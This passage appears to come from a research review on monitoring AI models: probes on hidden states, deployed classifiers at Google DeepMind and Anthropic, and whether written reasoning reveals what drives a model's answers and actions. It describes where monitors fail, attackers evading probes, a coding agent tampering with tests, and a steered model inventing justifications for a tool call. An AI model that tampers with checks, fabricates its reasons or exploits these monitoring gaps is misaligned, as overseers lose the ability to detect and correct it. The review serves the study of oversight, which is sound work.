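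With only 7% of its alarms correct, the detector would be a poor basis for blocking outputs but a reasonable one for choosing which outputs to check more carefully. If a slower second monitor confirms 90% of the bad outputs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, and the two monitors make unrelated errors, it will flag 72 bad outputs and about 10 good ones. That makes 88% of the final alarms correct. The second monitor has to examine only 11% of the outputs, but it never receives the 20 bad ones that the first detector missed.

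A predictor that uses only the request also cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task. If a coding agent tampers with its tests in 1% of its attempts at an ordinary task, the predictor must flag all of the attempts or none of them, and if it flags them all, only 1% of its alarms will be right. Reading the request can work well against misuse, where the request itself is the problem, but it is much less useful for catching a model that occasionally misbehaves on harmless requests.

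The opening of a chain of thought could help with such cases only if the misbehaviour starts there. In Merrill and Srivastava's experiments on deception, the first sentence that sharply changed the rate of deception came, on average, more than halfway through the reasoning.

### Probes in deployed models

Two laboratories have described probes built for real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes add very little computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. When a probe's result is uncertain, which happens in under 10% of cases, the system passes the request to a language model. The combination misses fewer attacks than the language model alone.

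Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which would be hard to maintain when prompts and attacks change in these ways. The probes also use only the user's input, so they classify the request and do not predict what Gemini will do.

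*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe that scores the exchange continuously as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a second stage examines the exchange more closely. In an earlier version without probes, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second, close to the 11% in the example above. In a "shadow deployment" on real traffic, the newer system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

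This probe monitors the model's output but is not designed to detect harmful responses in advance. Its training discourages forecasting because Cunningham and colleagues wanted it to treat the opening of a response as harmless if the response becomes harmful only later. The probe can still stop a harmful response partway through, which is often all a developer needs.

The commentary *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both companies now use systems in which a probe screens traffic first. Neither account describes a deployed probe that predicts a model's own misbehaviour from the start of its reasoning, and there appears to be no public record of one.

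### The argument against reading the reasoning

Developers commonly have one model read another's actions and reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Early prediction seems to undermine the second part of this practice, by the following argument:

1. A predictor can read the answer before the model writes its reasoning.
2. The answer is therefore fixed before the text.
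3. If the answer is fixed before the text, the text did not cause it.
4. Someone who reads the text may therefore miss what did cause it.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that an answer is fixed because it can be predicted. Cox and colleagues found that misleading reasoning can overturn even a highly predictable answer on anachronism questions. In those cases, the reasoning text is one of the causes of the answer.

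Even if an answer is fixed before the reasoning is written, an overseer may still learn from the text. The model produces both the reasoning and the answer from overlapping hidden states, so the reasoning can be evidence of the answer without causing it. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues' text monitor eventually matched their probe's performance. If the model acts only after it has finished reasoning, a monitor loses nothing by reading all of the reasoning first.

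The text is less dependable as evidence of the model's reasons. When Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector to steer a model into calling a tool, the model usually invented facts or intentions to justify the call. The argument's conclusion holds in cases like this, because the reasoning never mentioned the vector that caused the call. But an overseer who only needs to know that an agent is about to make an unsuitable call could still learn that from the text.

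The argument also applies only where a model can settle its answer without writing. On tasks like Parity and Cycle, where Qwen3-32B could only guess without written reasoning, the model has to do the calculation in the text, so a monitor can follow it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similarly limited case for monitoring the reasoning. They expect monitoring to miss some misbehaviour and warn that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile, but recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods.

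### When an agent's action settles

For agents, the timing matters more, because a monitor may have to intervene before the agent acts. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared when an agent's choice of action settles with when its reasoning states that choice. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

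Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced the model to choose a move at each point. They define "commitment" as the first point after which the preferred move never changes, so commitment again means a stable forced answer. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. This fits what Scalena and colleagues found for the same model on other tasks.

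In 752 of the 753 decisions with a clear written conclusion, the preferred move settled before that conclusion, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Part of this lead comes from how the conclusion is defined. A sentence counts as the conclusion only if no later sentence mentions a different move, so if an agent names its choice and then rechecks the alternatives, the conclusion is dated after the recheck. A reader could often guess the likely move from the text before that point.

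The lead also doesn't mean that the model had chosen from the start. Before any reasoning, it gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a random guess, and it changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Only 37% of decisions settled before the text first mentioned any move as an option. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move later changed at least once in 8.9% of cases.

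The settled preference was also easy to overturn. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct, then forced a choice.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Share switching to the second choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. But the model had to choose immediately after the edit. Many of these switches might not have lasted if it had kept reasoning, as with the false corrections that Zhou and colleagues inserted.

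By contrast, changing the hidden states had little effect. A probe could predict from the last 12 tokens' states how decided the agent was, but steering those states towards a particular move succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering with a random vector. Replacing the states with those from another decision redirected the choice in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues tested only a few kinds of edit, on one model in one grid. Still, changing the text was a much more effective way to alter the action than changing the hidden states the probe used. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the written reasoning doesn't affect what the agent does.

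### Models that need less written reasoning

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest on tasks the model can't do without it, and there are fewer such tasks than before. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report behind these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

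OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the trend to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after pretraining can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

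Answer probes suggest that early readability depends on what a model can answer without reasoning. If so, answers to harder questions should become readable earlier in these newer models, while the written reasoning becomes less necessary to reach them. But a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use its written reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to alter these models' reasoning on problems they can solve with or without it, and check whether the answers change.
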